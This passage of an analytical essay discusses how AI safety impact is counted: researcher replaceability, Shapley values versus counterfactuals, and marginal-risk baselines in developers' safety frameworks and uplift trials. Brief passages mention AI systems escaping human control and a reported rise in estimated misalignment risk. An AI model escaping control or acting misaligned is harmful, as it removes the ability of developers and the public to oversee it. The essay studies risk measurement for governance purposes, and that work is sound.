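The correlation doesn't prove that scale alone raised the scores, because the companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training. In that case, some of the 72 would disappear without the safety work. To separate the effects of scale and safety training, a researcher would have to train models of different sizes with and without the safety method. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as *Safetywashing* acknowledges, because a test that measures nothing useful could also be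 unrelated to capability.

### Who replaces a safety researcher who leaves?

In October 2026 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He conceded that staff have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He said that organisations such as LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safe AI, need more time and more people.

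Researchers have both left and joined Anthropic. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced a move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described giving up a job at a large funder of safety work to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude.

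People may stay at AI companies without thinking the companies are safe. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of catastrophe, key remaining staff publicly endorsed his warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In remarks that Bengio quotes, Coxon said many colleagues had accepted that the race would happen and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Their counterfactual baseline is that the race would continue without them. Bengio rejects that fatalism and insists that they have a choice.

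Whether a researcher should leave a company depends largely on who would replace her. Suppose her safety work is worth 10 units there and would be worth 6 at a non-profit that could not otherwise fill the post. If the company replaces her with someone whose work is worth 8, and who would otherwise have done nothing for safety, her move gains 6 units and loses 2, for a net gain of 4. If the company leaves her post empty, the move loses all 10 units and gains 6, for a net loss of 4. The move breaks even if the replacement's work is worth 4 units.

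The same reasoning applies to any harm she does by helping the company build models faster. If an equally able successor would take over at once, her departure will hardly slow the company down. If nobody could replace her, it will slow the company more, but more safety work will also go undone.

Bengio's letter addresses many people at once, and how replaceable they are depends on how many leave. A company can probably fill one vacancy from a large pool of applicants, but it might struggle to replace a hundred experienced researchers in the same month. Its rivals might then move ahead, however. Public resignations can also influence voters and governments, whoever fills the jobs. Thomas-Walters suggests asking employers how long vacancies last, how often they readvertise them and why searches fail. Answers about safety jobs at AI companies would help the staff there judge who, if anyone,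 would replace them.

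## Can credit be shared out without choosing a baseline?

When several people contribute to one result, their individual impacts often don't add up to the value of that result. Suppose two funders split the cost of a safety project worth 100 units, and either would have paid for all of it if the other had refused. Each then has an impact of 0. If instead one supplies the money and the other supplies the only team able to do the work, the project needs both. Each then has an impact of 100, for a total of 200.

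The arithmetic is correct in both cases. Each contributor's individual impact is measured against a world that still contains the other. Their joint impact has to be measured against a different baseline, a world with neither of them, and is 100 each time.

Overcounting can make good work look cheaper than it is. Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines that saving a life takes a charity to deliver the help, an evaluator to find the charity, a philosopher to popularise the idea and a donor, each spending $5,000. All four can truthfully report that they saved a life for $5,000, but together they spent $20,000. Saving another life would cost another $20,000 if someone had to repeat all four steps, but it would cost a new donor only $5,000 if the evaluator and the philosopher had already finished their work.

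### Parfit's rescue missions

Credit could be shared by dividing the total benefit by the number of people who took part, but this can lead someone to choose the option that saves fewer lives. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls this the "share-of-the-total view" and treats it as the first of five mistakes in moral mathematics. In his example, floodwater has trapped 100 miners, and it takes four people to raise the lift that saves them. Four others are ready to go. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten people on your own. Your share of the joint rescue would be 100 lives divided by five, or 20, so on this view you should join. The ten people would then die, even though the other four could have saved the miners without you.

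Parfit then changes the case so that only four people, including you, can reach the platform, and you could save 50 people elsewhere instead. If you count only your share of the joint rescue, which is 25 lives, you should leave, and the 100 miners die. Parfit's rule is to choose the act that leaves the most people alive. In this second case, he accepts that each of the four may say they saved 100 lives, because each did so with the others' help.

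That rule has trouble with results that would have happened anyway. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman made a difference. Parfit therefore proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, or right because the set does good. The two funders who would each have paid did something worth 100 together, though neither did alone. To exclude bystanders, he defined the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the result by all acting differently. The victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire is not part of the group because the two gunmen acting differently would have been enough.

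If five people stand on a platform that needs four, any two of them could have caused the miners' deaths by staying away, so there are ten smallest groups that could have changed the outcome instead of one. Parfit's answer was that nobody has a moral reason to join a group they believe is already large enough. To apply it, you have to predict what the others will do, as you do for an ordinary counterfactual baseline.

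Ben Eggleston, in *Does Participation Matter?*, argues that Parfit's view of groups is inconsistent with his attack on shares. If taking part can matter when it changes nothing, it is hard to say why the fifth rescuer shouldn't join. Parfit gave up the appeal to groups in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), where he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are enough, provided we judge people by what they had reason to expect. A funder who isn't sure that the other will pay has a reason to contribute, because the money might be decisive. Parfit also explained that shares are harmless only when the average effect of each contribution equals the effect of adding one more. Estimates of an AI safety career's impact fail this test if returns diminish.

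### Averaging over every order of joining

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a more careful way to divide a total. Imagine that the contributors join a project one at a time, and credit each with the value they add on joining. An actor's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. For two actors, A and B, with v standing for the value of what a given set of actors would achieve, A's share is

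½[v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)]

| | Either funder would have paid | Both contributors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody takes part | 0 | 0 |
| Value with A alone | 100 | 0 |
| Value with B alone | 100 | 0 |
| Value with both | 100 | 100 |
| Impact of each, measured separately | 0 | 100 |
| Shapley value of each | 50 | 50 |

In the first case, whoever joins first adds 100 and the other adds nothing. In the second, whoever joins last adds the 100. Each actor joins first in half the orders, so each gets 50 in both cases.

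Shapley's 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, derives the Shapley value from three axioms and proves that no other rule satisfies all three. Under this rule, the shares always add up to the total, interchangeable actors get equal shares, and an actor who never changes anything gets none.

Sempere argues that charities and donors should use Shapley values because people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can do less good together. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and is worth 15 units, while Q and R cost $1,000 each and are worth 10 units each. If both give to P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, compared with 10 from funding Q or R. But funding P produces only 15 units in total, while funding Q and R produces 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each if they fund P and 10 each if they fund Q and R, so choosing by Shapley value leads to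 the better outcome.

The Shapley value also removes an incentive to go last. If Alice waits until Bob has paid for half of P, she can treat his money as already there and claim all 15 units for herself. The method also counters the excuse, sometimes used by competing AI developers, that others would have done the same thing anyway. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, when the first release does all the damage. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the harm.

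Shapley values also give replaceable workers some credit. If three equally good applicants with nothing else to do compete for a job that produces 100 units, each applicant's counterfactual impact is 0 and the employer's is 100. The Shapley values are 8.3 for each applicant, hired or not, and 75 for the employer. Based on examples like this, Sempere suspects that much of the credit for a job belongs to whoever created it.

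### When a fair share is bad advice

Now suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. Alice can complete P and produce 15 units, or fund Q and produce 10 while Bob's money goes to waste. Her Shapley share of P is still only 7.5 units, so if she chooses the project with the larger share, she funds Q and the world loses 5 units. The same problem arises in Parfit's miners example, where the Shapley values are the same 20 and 25 lives that led to the wrong choice before.

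The forum comment *I think in this case counterfactuals are more useful than Shapley values* describes a donor who has $5,000 and could fund an intervention that would save three lives, but another donor is 99.9% certain to fund it. Paying for it saves an extra 0.003 lives on average. With two possible donors, the Shapley value is about 1.5 lives, which is higher than that of an alternative that would certainly save one life and that nobody else will fund.

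Defenders of the Shapley value reply that only people whose decisions are still open should count as players. Once Bob has paid, Alice is the only player, and her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact of 15. This corrects the advice, but only by returning to the ordinary counterfactual. An analyst must also judge whose decisions are still open, which is the same judgment needed to choose between a frozen-policy and an expected-response baseline.

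David Manheim argues in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* that when a large funder makes a decision, other funders' decisions are nearly always still open, because funders meet again every year and adjust to each other. He criticises GiveWell for asking whether its grants lead the Global Fund, a large international health funder, to spend less, because he thinks this treats a partner as an adversary. But GiveWell needs to know the answer, because its impact depends on what the Global Fund does with any money the grants free up.

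In Manheim's best example, three teams try to make a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If each team decides whether to invest based only on its own 12.5%, all three might stay out of a project that was well worth doing.

A commenter gave the vaccine a value of 8 and each attempt a cost of 2. The expected net gain is 2 with one team, 2 with two teams, and only 1 with three. If there are three possible teams, each has a Shapley value of ⅓. Because this is positive, all three go ahead and lose half the possible gain. A team that knew the other two were committed would stay out, because it would add only 1 at a cost of 2. But if all three wrongly assume that the others are committed, nobody starts and the gain is zero. The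 commenter's solution was for the teams to agree among themselves on who goes ahead. Another commenter objected that a positive Shapley value shows only that taking part beats doing nothing, and that teams should compare it with other uses of their money. That is a fair point about budgets, but in this example the third team does better by doing nothing.

The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends counterfactuals against the Alice and Bob problem. For example, four rescuers can save 100 people at a mine by working together, or 50 each by working alone. If one pulls out and the others then also work alone, they save 200 people instead of 100, so pulling out is right under a correct counterfactual. If the others will go to the mine regardless, joining them is right. This reasoning works for each rescuer individually, but Alice and Bob can still reach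 a worse joint outcome. If each correctly expects the other to fund P whatever happens, each does best by funding P, and they end up with 15. Parfit discussed cases like this in 1988 and thought that two well-informed people would usually expect each other to aim for the best outcome. If Alice and Bob can talk, they also don't have to guess what the other will do.

### Who counts as a player?

Credit also depends on how an analyst divides the world into actors. Sempere imagines an Indian state government that vaccinates 3 million people, and a small charity whose reminders raise the number to 3.5 million. If the government is one player, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the same government is instead counted as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each. The charity's counterfactual impact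 is 500,000 vaccinations in both cases.

There is no natural limit to the list of people who could share credit. The philosopher Leif Wenar has asked why a donor should take all the credit for saving a Malawian boy from malaria when the boy's mother chose to trust the aid workers and use the net. The 2026 blog post responds with two cases in which you pay $100 to have life-saving medicine delivered, once by a person and once by a robot. If people share credit and robots don't, the second payment counts for twice as much, even though the same patient survives at the same price. This is a serious objection to using shares of credit to choose between the deliveries, but a weaker objection to thanking the person who delivered the medicine.

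Manheim calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct", but concedes in a footnote that it is unique only after someone decides whether to allocate credit to groups or individuals. Stan Pinsent is more cautious, writing in the 2023 introduction *Shapley values* that there is no mathematically "correct" way to assign credit.

### The baselines inside the calculation

The Shapley value doesn't remove the need for a baseline. A counterfactual estimate for one actor compares two outcomes, while the Shapley value needs four outcomes for two actors, 1,024 for ten, and more than a billion for 30. Only one of these, the outcome in which everyone took part, actually happened. Sampling from the possible orders reduces the computation, but someone still has to supply a value for each combination sampled. Sempere, writing later as NunoSempere, called Shapley values "even more impossible" than randomised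 trials for existential risk, and suggested reducing estimates in proportion to the number of people needed. That rough correction helps when everyone is indispensable. It doesn't help with the two funders who would each have paid, because each one's counterfactual estimate is already zero and dividing it leaves it at zero.

Even the case with no contributors requires an assumption. In the standard mathematics, as H. P. Young sets it out in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, the value of the empty group is zero by definition, so an analyst who uses the formula must subtract the value of whatever would have happened without any of the contributors. Suppose that both contributors to the safety project are indispensable to it, but that without it someone else would have produced work worth 60. Only 40 of the project's 100 units are then left to share, and each contributor gets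 20 instead of 50.

Replaceability affects the shares by changing what the other combinations are worth. If there is a 70% chance that somebody outside the calculation would have taken B's place, A alone is worth 70 on average, so A's share rises from 50 to 85 and B's falls from 50 to 15.

Sempere's treatment of charities that attract other people's money has the same feature. In one example, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets, and this leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000. If Gates would otherwise have spent that money on something half as valuable, the Shapley values are $1.1 million for the malaria charity and $300,000 for Gates. The charity's share rises to $1.2 million if the alternative was worthless and falls to $1 million if the alternative was as good as bed nets. People who disagree about what Gates would have done will therefore also disagree about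 how much credit the charity deserves.

Credit is also hard to divide when the outcome for one group depends on what everyone outside it does. Two AI companies that agree on a safety standard may achieve a lot if their rivals act separately, but very little if the rivals join forces to undercut them. The standard Shapley value can't account for this because it gives each group a single number, whatever outsiders do. *A Value for Games with n Players and r Alternatives* notes that there are many ways to extend it to such cases, including an infinite family of rules that all satisfy axioms like Shapley's. The analyst therefore has to choose a rule as well as a forecast of what outsiders would do.

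Wenar and his critic may be answering different questions. A reader of the 2026 post suggested that Wenar was asking how to divide credit, while Parfit's argument is about how to decide what to do. Shapley values suit dividing credit, for example when several funders report on a joint project and want their figures to add up to its total impact. To decide what to do, a funder needs the counterfactual impact of each option, including how others would respond. Funders who can decide together should compare their joint options.

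The two funders who split the cost of the safety project can each put 50 units in their annual reports, but that figure won't help either of them decide whether to renew the grant. If one would gladly pay the whole cost, the other can spend its money elsewhere. But if both withdraw because each assumes the other will pay, the project closes, so they should talk to each other first.

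## Against what do developers measure the danger of a new model?

AI companies have to choose a baseline when they decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Many now judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to that baseline, which can be large or small depending on the baseline they choose.

The table compares a hypothetical model with five common baselines. In this example, teams of amateurs attempt a dangerous laboratory project, and 10% of those that use the model succeed.

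| Baseline | Teams that succeed in the baseline | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2023 | 2% | 8 points |
| Today's internet, without AI | 3% | 7 points |
| The company's previous model | 7% | 3 points |
| The riskiest model already available | 9% | 1 point |
| Help from a human expert | 30% | none |

In this example, the first two rows differ because laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2023, which has nothing to do with AI. Depending on the baseline, the company could truthfully report that its model adds eight percentage points, one point or nothing. The last figure is the least reassuring, because most amateurs have no expert to help them, so a model that is worse than an expert can still make them much more dangerous.

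### What the companies compare with

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that companies did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they used. In the table above, the first two baselines are pre-AI and the riskiest available model is post-AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the approaches of six of its members in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Some of them mention open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

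| Developer | Comparison in its framework, June 2025 | Does the baseline include rivals' current models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline, when first assessing a model without safeguards | No |
| Microsoft | Tools and information now available, including open-weight models | Yes |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other leading models | Yes |
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools | Not stated |
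| Google | Widely available models not known to have contributed to severe risks, when adjusting security levels | Yes |
| OpenAI | Similar systems that rivals have released with weaker safeguards, when adjusting its own | Yes |

Meta's and Anthropic's approaches could give opposite answers about the same model. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, Meta would find that the new one made no "net new" outcome possible, while Anthropic's comparison with 2023 would show the whole increase in danger since then. Amazon's answer would depend on whether its staff counted the rival's model as an existing tool.

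The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 applies the 2023 comparison to one threshold, which covers new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

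Without the date in the footnote, a rival's model could make the threshold meaningless. Once any available model could replace the specialist, teams would no longer need to recruit one, so every later model with the same ability would fall below the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for help with known weapons has no such date. It covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but doesn't specify what that help is compared with.

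### How small increases add up

If each release is allowed to add up to 10% to the risk left by the last one, a risk of 1% can grow to 1.1% after one release, 1.6% after five and 3.1% after twelve, more than triple the original level. One developer releasing two models a year would take six years to make twelve releases, but six developers at the same pace, each measuring against the riskiest model available, would take one year. If the 10% limit applied instead to the total increase since the start, it would block the second release, which would take the risk to 21% above its original level.

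*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It accepts comparisons with other models as useful evidence about a release, as long as they aren't the only comparison. Ziosi and colleagues call the problem a "boiling frog" dynamic and think it may get worse when companies benchmark themselves against each other. Two developers could take turns going slightly beyond each other's latest model, each always citing the other's model as the baseline.

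One reckless company can also raise the baseline for everyone, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. If that company releases a model that doubles the risk, the next developer can add 10% to the doubled figure and still describe its own contribution as small.

European transport regulation uses a similar comparison, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Under a principle called GAMAB, from its French initials, a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The principle suits trains better than AI models because a new train often replaces an old one, so the total risk stays the same if both are equally safe. A new AI model is usually added to those already in use, and people may use it for things nobody did with the old ones.

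Companies have a motive to choose a late baseline. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss limits on risk, such as a cap on how many percentage points a system may add to the probability of a given harm. They warn that such limits may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A company can easily do this by choosing a later baseline, which lowers the estimate without requiring anyone to falsify a measurement.

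Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of risk are so unreliable, and use risk limits to help decide where to set those thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company must add safeguards, such as being able to guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. The threshold doesn't change when a rival releases a new model, unless it is defined relative to what is currently available.

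Chen and Alaga recommend that developers specify whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Specifying the baseline would take almost no effort. Preparing to reduce total risk is much harder, because by then the risk will probably come from many companies' models, and nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded.

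### Trials with a control group

Researchers can measure part of the added danger in an uplift trial. They randomly divide volunteers into two groups, set both the same tasks, and let only one group use AI models. The uplift is the difference in how well the groups do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons in its trials before the release of Claude Opus 4, and that this contributed to its choice of stricter safeguards for that model.

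The control group is the baseline, so the measured uplift depends on which tools that group can use. People using the invented model in the first table would do equally well whichever tools the control group had. If the control group could use only the internet, 3% of it would succeed, and the uplift would be more than threefold. If it could use the riskiest model already available, 9% would succeed, and the uplift would be only 1.1-fold.

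Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so an ordinary internet search no longer provides a baseline without AI, and researchers who want one have to construct it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest trial in a physical laboratory when it appeared. They blocked AI tools on the control group's computers and network, but four of the 76 people in that group still reported using AI occasionally. If many more had done so, the trial would have underestimated the uplift.

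The trial took place at the research organisation Active Site in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked for eight weeks, without a teacher, on tasks that represent the main stages of making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One of the researchers wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the aim was to test whether AI's success on written tests carried over to practical work by novices.

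Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people in either group succeeded that this result can't show AI made no difference. When Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, people with AI were also more likely to reach that step.

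The trial also showed how badly people can misjudge an unmeasured baseline. The researchers designed it assuming that 18.8% of the control group would complete the core tasks, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12%, but only 6.6% did. In contrast, one skill that specialists usually learn from a mentor proved easier than expected, and 55% of the control group mastered it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

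Zhang and colleagues, at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, found a much larger effect on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.2 times as accurate as novices restricted to the internet. The two trials had similar control groups and used models from about the same period, so the gap between 1.4 and 4.2 probably exists mostly because AI models help more with answering questions than with work that requires manual skill.

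The same study shows that a human baseline depends on the conditions people work under. Novices with AI outperformed experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, and they might have done better with more time. In one of the longer tasks, the researchers gave all the novices a published paper central to the problem. The researchers think this probably reduced the measured uplift, since the control group no longer had to find the paper.

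Both trials compared AI with no AI, so neither measures what a new model adds to an older one. Measuring that would require a control group using the older model, and often a very large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 22%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 6,500 people in each group. For a rise from 20% to 60%, a little over 20 in each would be enough. A company that runs small trials comparing each model with the previous one could therefore find no significant difference every time, even if the success rate tripled over several models.

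### Estimating the risk without AI first

Success at a task is only part of the risk, which also depends on how many people try and how much harm they do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation SaferAI, combine these factors in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They have applied the method mainly to cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They break down the chance of success further, into the steps an attacker has to complete.

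They first estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of language models, relying on historical frequencies, incident reports and specialists' judgment. Then they ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve problems up to a given difficulty. The experts give a range as well as a best guess, and revise their answers in a version of the Delphi method. A computer simulation combines the ranges into an estimate of total harm with AI. The marginal risk is the difference between this estimate and the first one.

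In an invented example, ten criminal groups each make two attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs its victims $50 million, so the expected damage is $50 million a year. With AI, 15 groups make three attempts each, 8% succeed and each success costs $60 million, which raises the expected damage to $216 million. An uplift trial would detect only the 1.6-fold rise in the success rate, although expected damage has more than quadrupled.

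The first set of estimates is hard to get right. Criminals already use AI, so recent records of attacks include its effects, while older records don't reflect other changes since then. In a small check on the specialists' review, Murray and colleagues altered three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can recognise a badly wrong baseline, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 5% chance of success from a 7% one.

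Murray and colleagues admit that there is no pre-AI baseline for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Criminals attacked computers before language models existed, but without advanced AI there is no system to lose control of. Measured against a pre-AI world, all of this risk is therefore marginal risk, and subtracting the baseline doesn't make it easier to estimate. A post-AI baseline is still possible, since other companies' systems might escape control too, but the analyst then has to estimate the absolute risk from those systems.

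### What a search engine already provides

Marginal risk is still a useful measure. It is easier to assess than total risk, and it leaves out what people could find without the model. A model's correct answers to 80 out of 100 questions about dangerous biology are much less alarming if people with a search engine can answer 75. The Frontier Model Forum regards safety frameworks as especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Holding back a model that adds almost no risk would deprive people of its benefits and improve safety very little.

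This is a better argument for subtracting what a search engine provides than for subtracting what other AI models provide. AI companies aren't responsible for the information in textbooks and can't remove it by withholding a model. They are responsible for their own earlier models, though, and can still restrict the ones they run on their own servers. A company that uses its previous model as the baseline counts a danger it created as part of the existing risk.

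A fixed date has drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a developer who keeps to an old standard may fall behind less careful rivals. In the first table, the model seems to have added eight points since 2023, but one of them comes from cheaper equipment. Comparing the model with a version of today's world without AI would remove this error, but that world gets harder to reconstruct as AI becomes part of ordinary work.

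The post-AI baseline is the right one for estimating what a single release changes, if other models will remain available whatever the developer does. It can't show whether the total danger from AI is acceptable, because it subtracts most of that danger. Anthropic's policy provides for reporting both marginal and absolute risk, and the company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risks from other developers' models. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report.

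### Models that anyone can download

The choice of baseline matters most for open-weight models, since their developers can't withdraw them after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) treats the added risk as minimal if a model only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them.

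But a closed model's capability is a poor guide to what a malicious user can get from it. Suppose the best closed model could help 10% of amateur teams succeed, but its safeguards keep the figure to 4%. An open-weight model that could help 8% is less capable, but once someone removes its safeguards, it raises the share of teams that can succeed from 4% to 8%. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this. They want developers to test what a skilled attacker could extract from a model, and to treat open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of capability. A developer who followed only the advice on lighter measures could miss the added danger.

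Once the open-weight model is public, 8% becomes the baseline for later models, so the next one can look harmless by comparison. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describes judging each open-weight release against the previous one as a "slippery slope". Tse and colleagues also recognise that small increases can compound, and recommend that developers periodically review whether the threshold for release should change. Such a review can prevent the next release, but it can't return the baseline to 4%.

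## Does one company's restraint lower the total risk if its rivals carry on?

A developer that holds back a dangerous model removes its own contribution to the risk, but the total may hardly change if other companies would have caused a catastrophe anyway. Suppose n developers each have an independent chance p of causing one. The total risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If one developer withdraws, it falls by

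p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

This is the chance that the developer would have caused a catastrophe and none of the others would. The table gives the results for three developers.

| Risk from each developer | Total with three | Total with two | Removed by one withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97% | 1.99% | 0.98 points |
| 10% | 27.1% | 19% | 8.1 points |
| 33.3% | 70.4% | 55.6% | 14.8 points |
| 80% | 99.2% | 96% | 3.2 points |

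If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, one developer's withdrawal lowers the total risk by almost a full percentage point. If each has an 80% chance, it lowers the total by only 3.2 points, because the other two will probably cause a catastrophe anyway. "Our rivals will go ahead regardless" is therefore a poor excuse when each developer's risk is small and independent of the others'.

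However, developers use similar methods and may fail for the same reason. If there is a 1% chance that a shared method is unsafe, and any developer using it would then cause a catastrophe, the total risk is still 1% after one of three developers withdraws.

Rivals may also react to the company's departure. If its customers and staff move to the remaining two companies, which then speed up, and their risk rises from 1% to 1.5% each, the gain disappears. If the two instead slow down because they have less competition, and their risk falls to 0.8% each, the total drops to 1.6%.

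### How Anthropic changed its baseline

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, left other companies' advanced models out of the baseline, so a rival's dangerous model didn't make one of Anthropic's more acceptable. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

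In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If a rival passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because its addition to the risk "would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0, of February 2026, went further by dropping Anthropic's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That promise had implied that Anthropic would pause if it had no such measures. The new version also separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model now appears only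 among the recommendations.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain that the new policy reversed the company's starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and would weaken them only if rivals lacked similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

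Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests could no longer show that its models were safe, but they did not show that the models were dangerous, so the case for action by others was weak. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

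In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this has not happened yet.

Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic can still argue that its systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies on this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must also explain:

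- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors';
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits it expects from going ahead;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the risk report, but heavy reliance on this argument requires approval from the board and the trust. The word "unavoidably" excludes any chance that Anthropic's own conduct could change what its rivals do.

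Anthropic also makes three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
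| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if it has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that the pace must be double both the past pace and the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help, so a model does not qualify merely by offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

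None of the three commitments covers a close race with a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

Anthropic does not appear to have relied on the marginal argument yet. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assessed both the risk its systems add on top of other developers' systems and the risk if the whole industry had similar models and practices. Anthropic rated all four of its priority risks low or very low, and justified continuing on that basis. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report also covers both kinds of risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic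 had raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but still considered the most serious risks low.

A company that rates the industry-wide risk as low never has to ask its board to approve an argument about rivals, so the ratings need outside scrutiny. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case in the February report that the risk from automated research was very low.

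### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly considered marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

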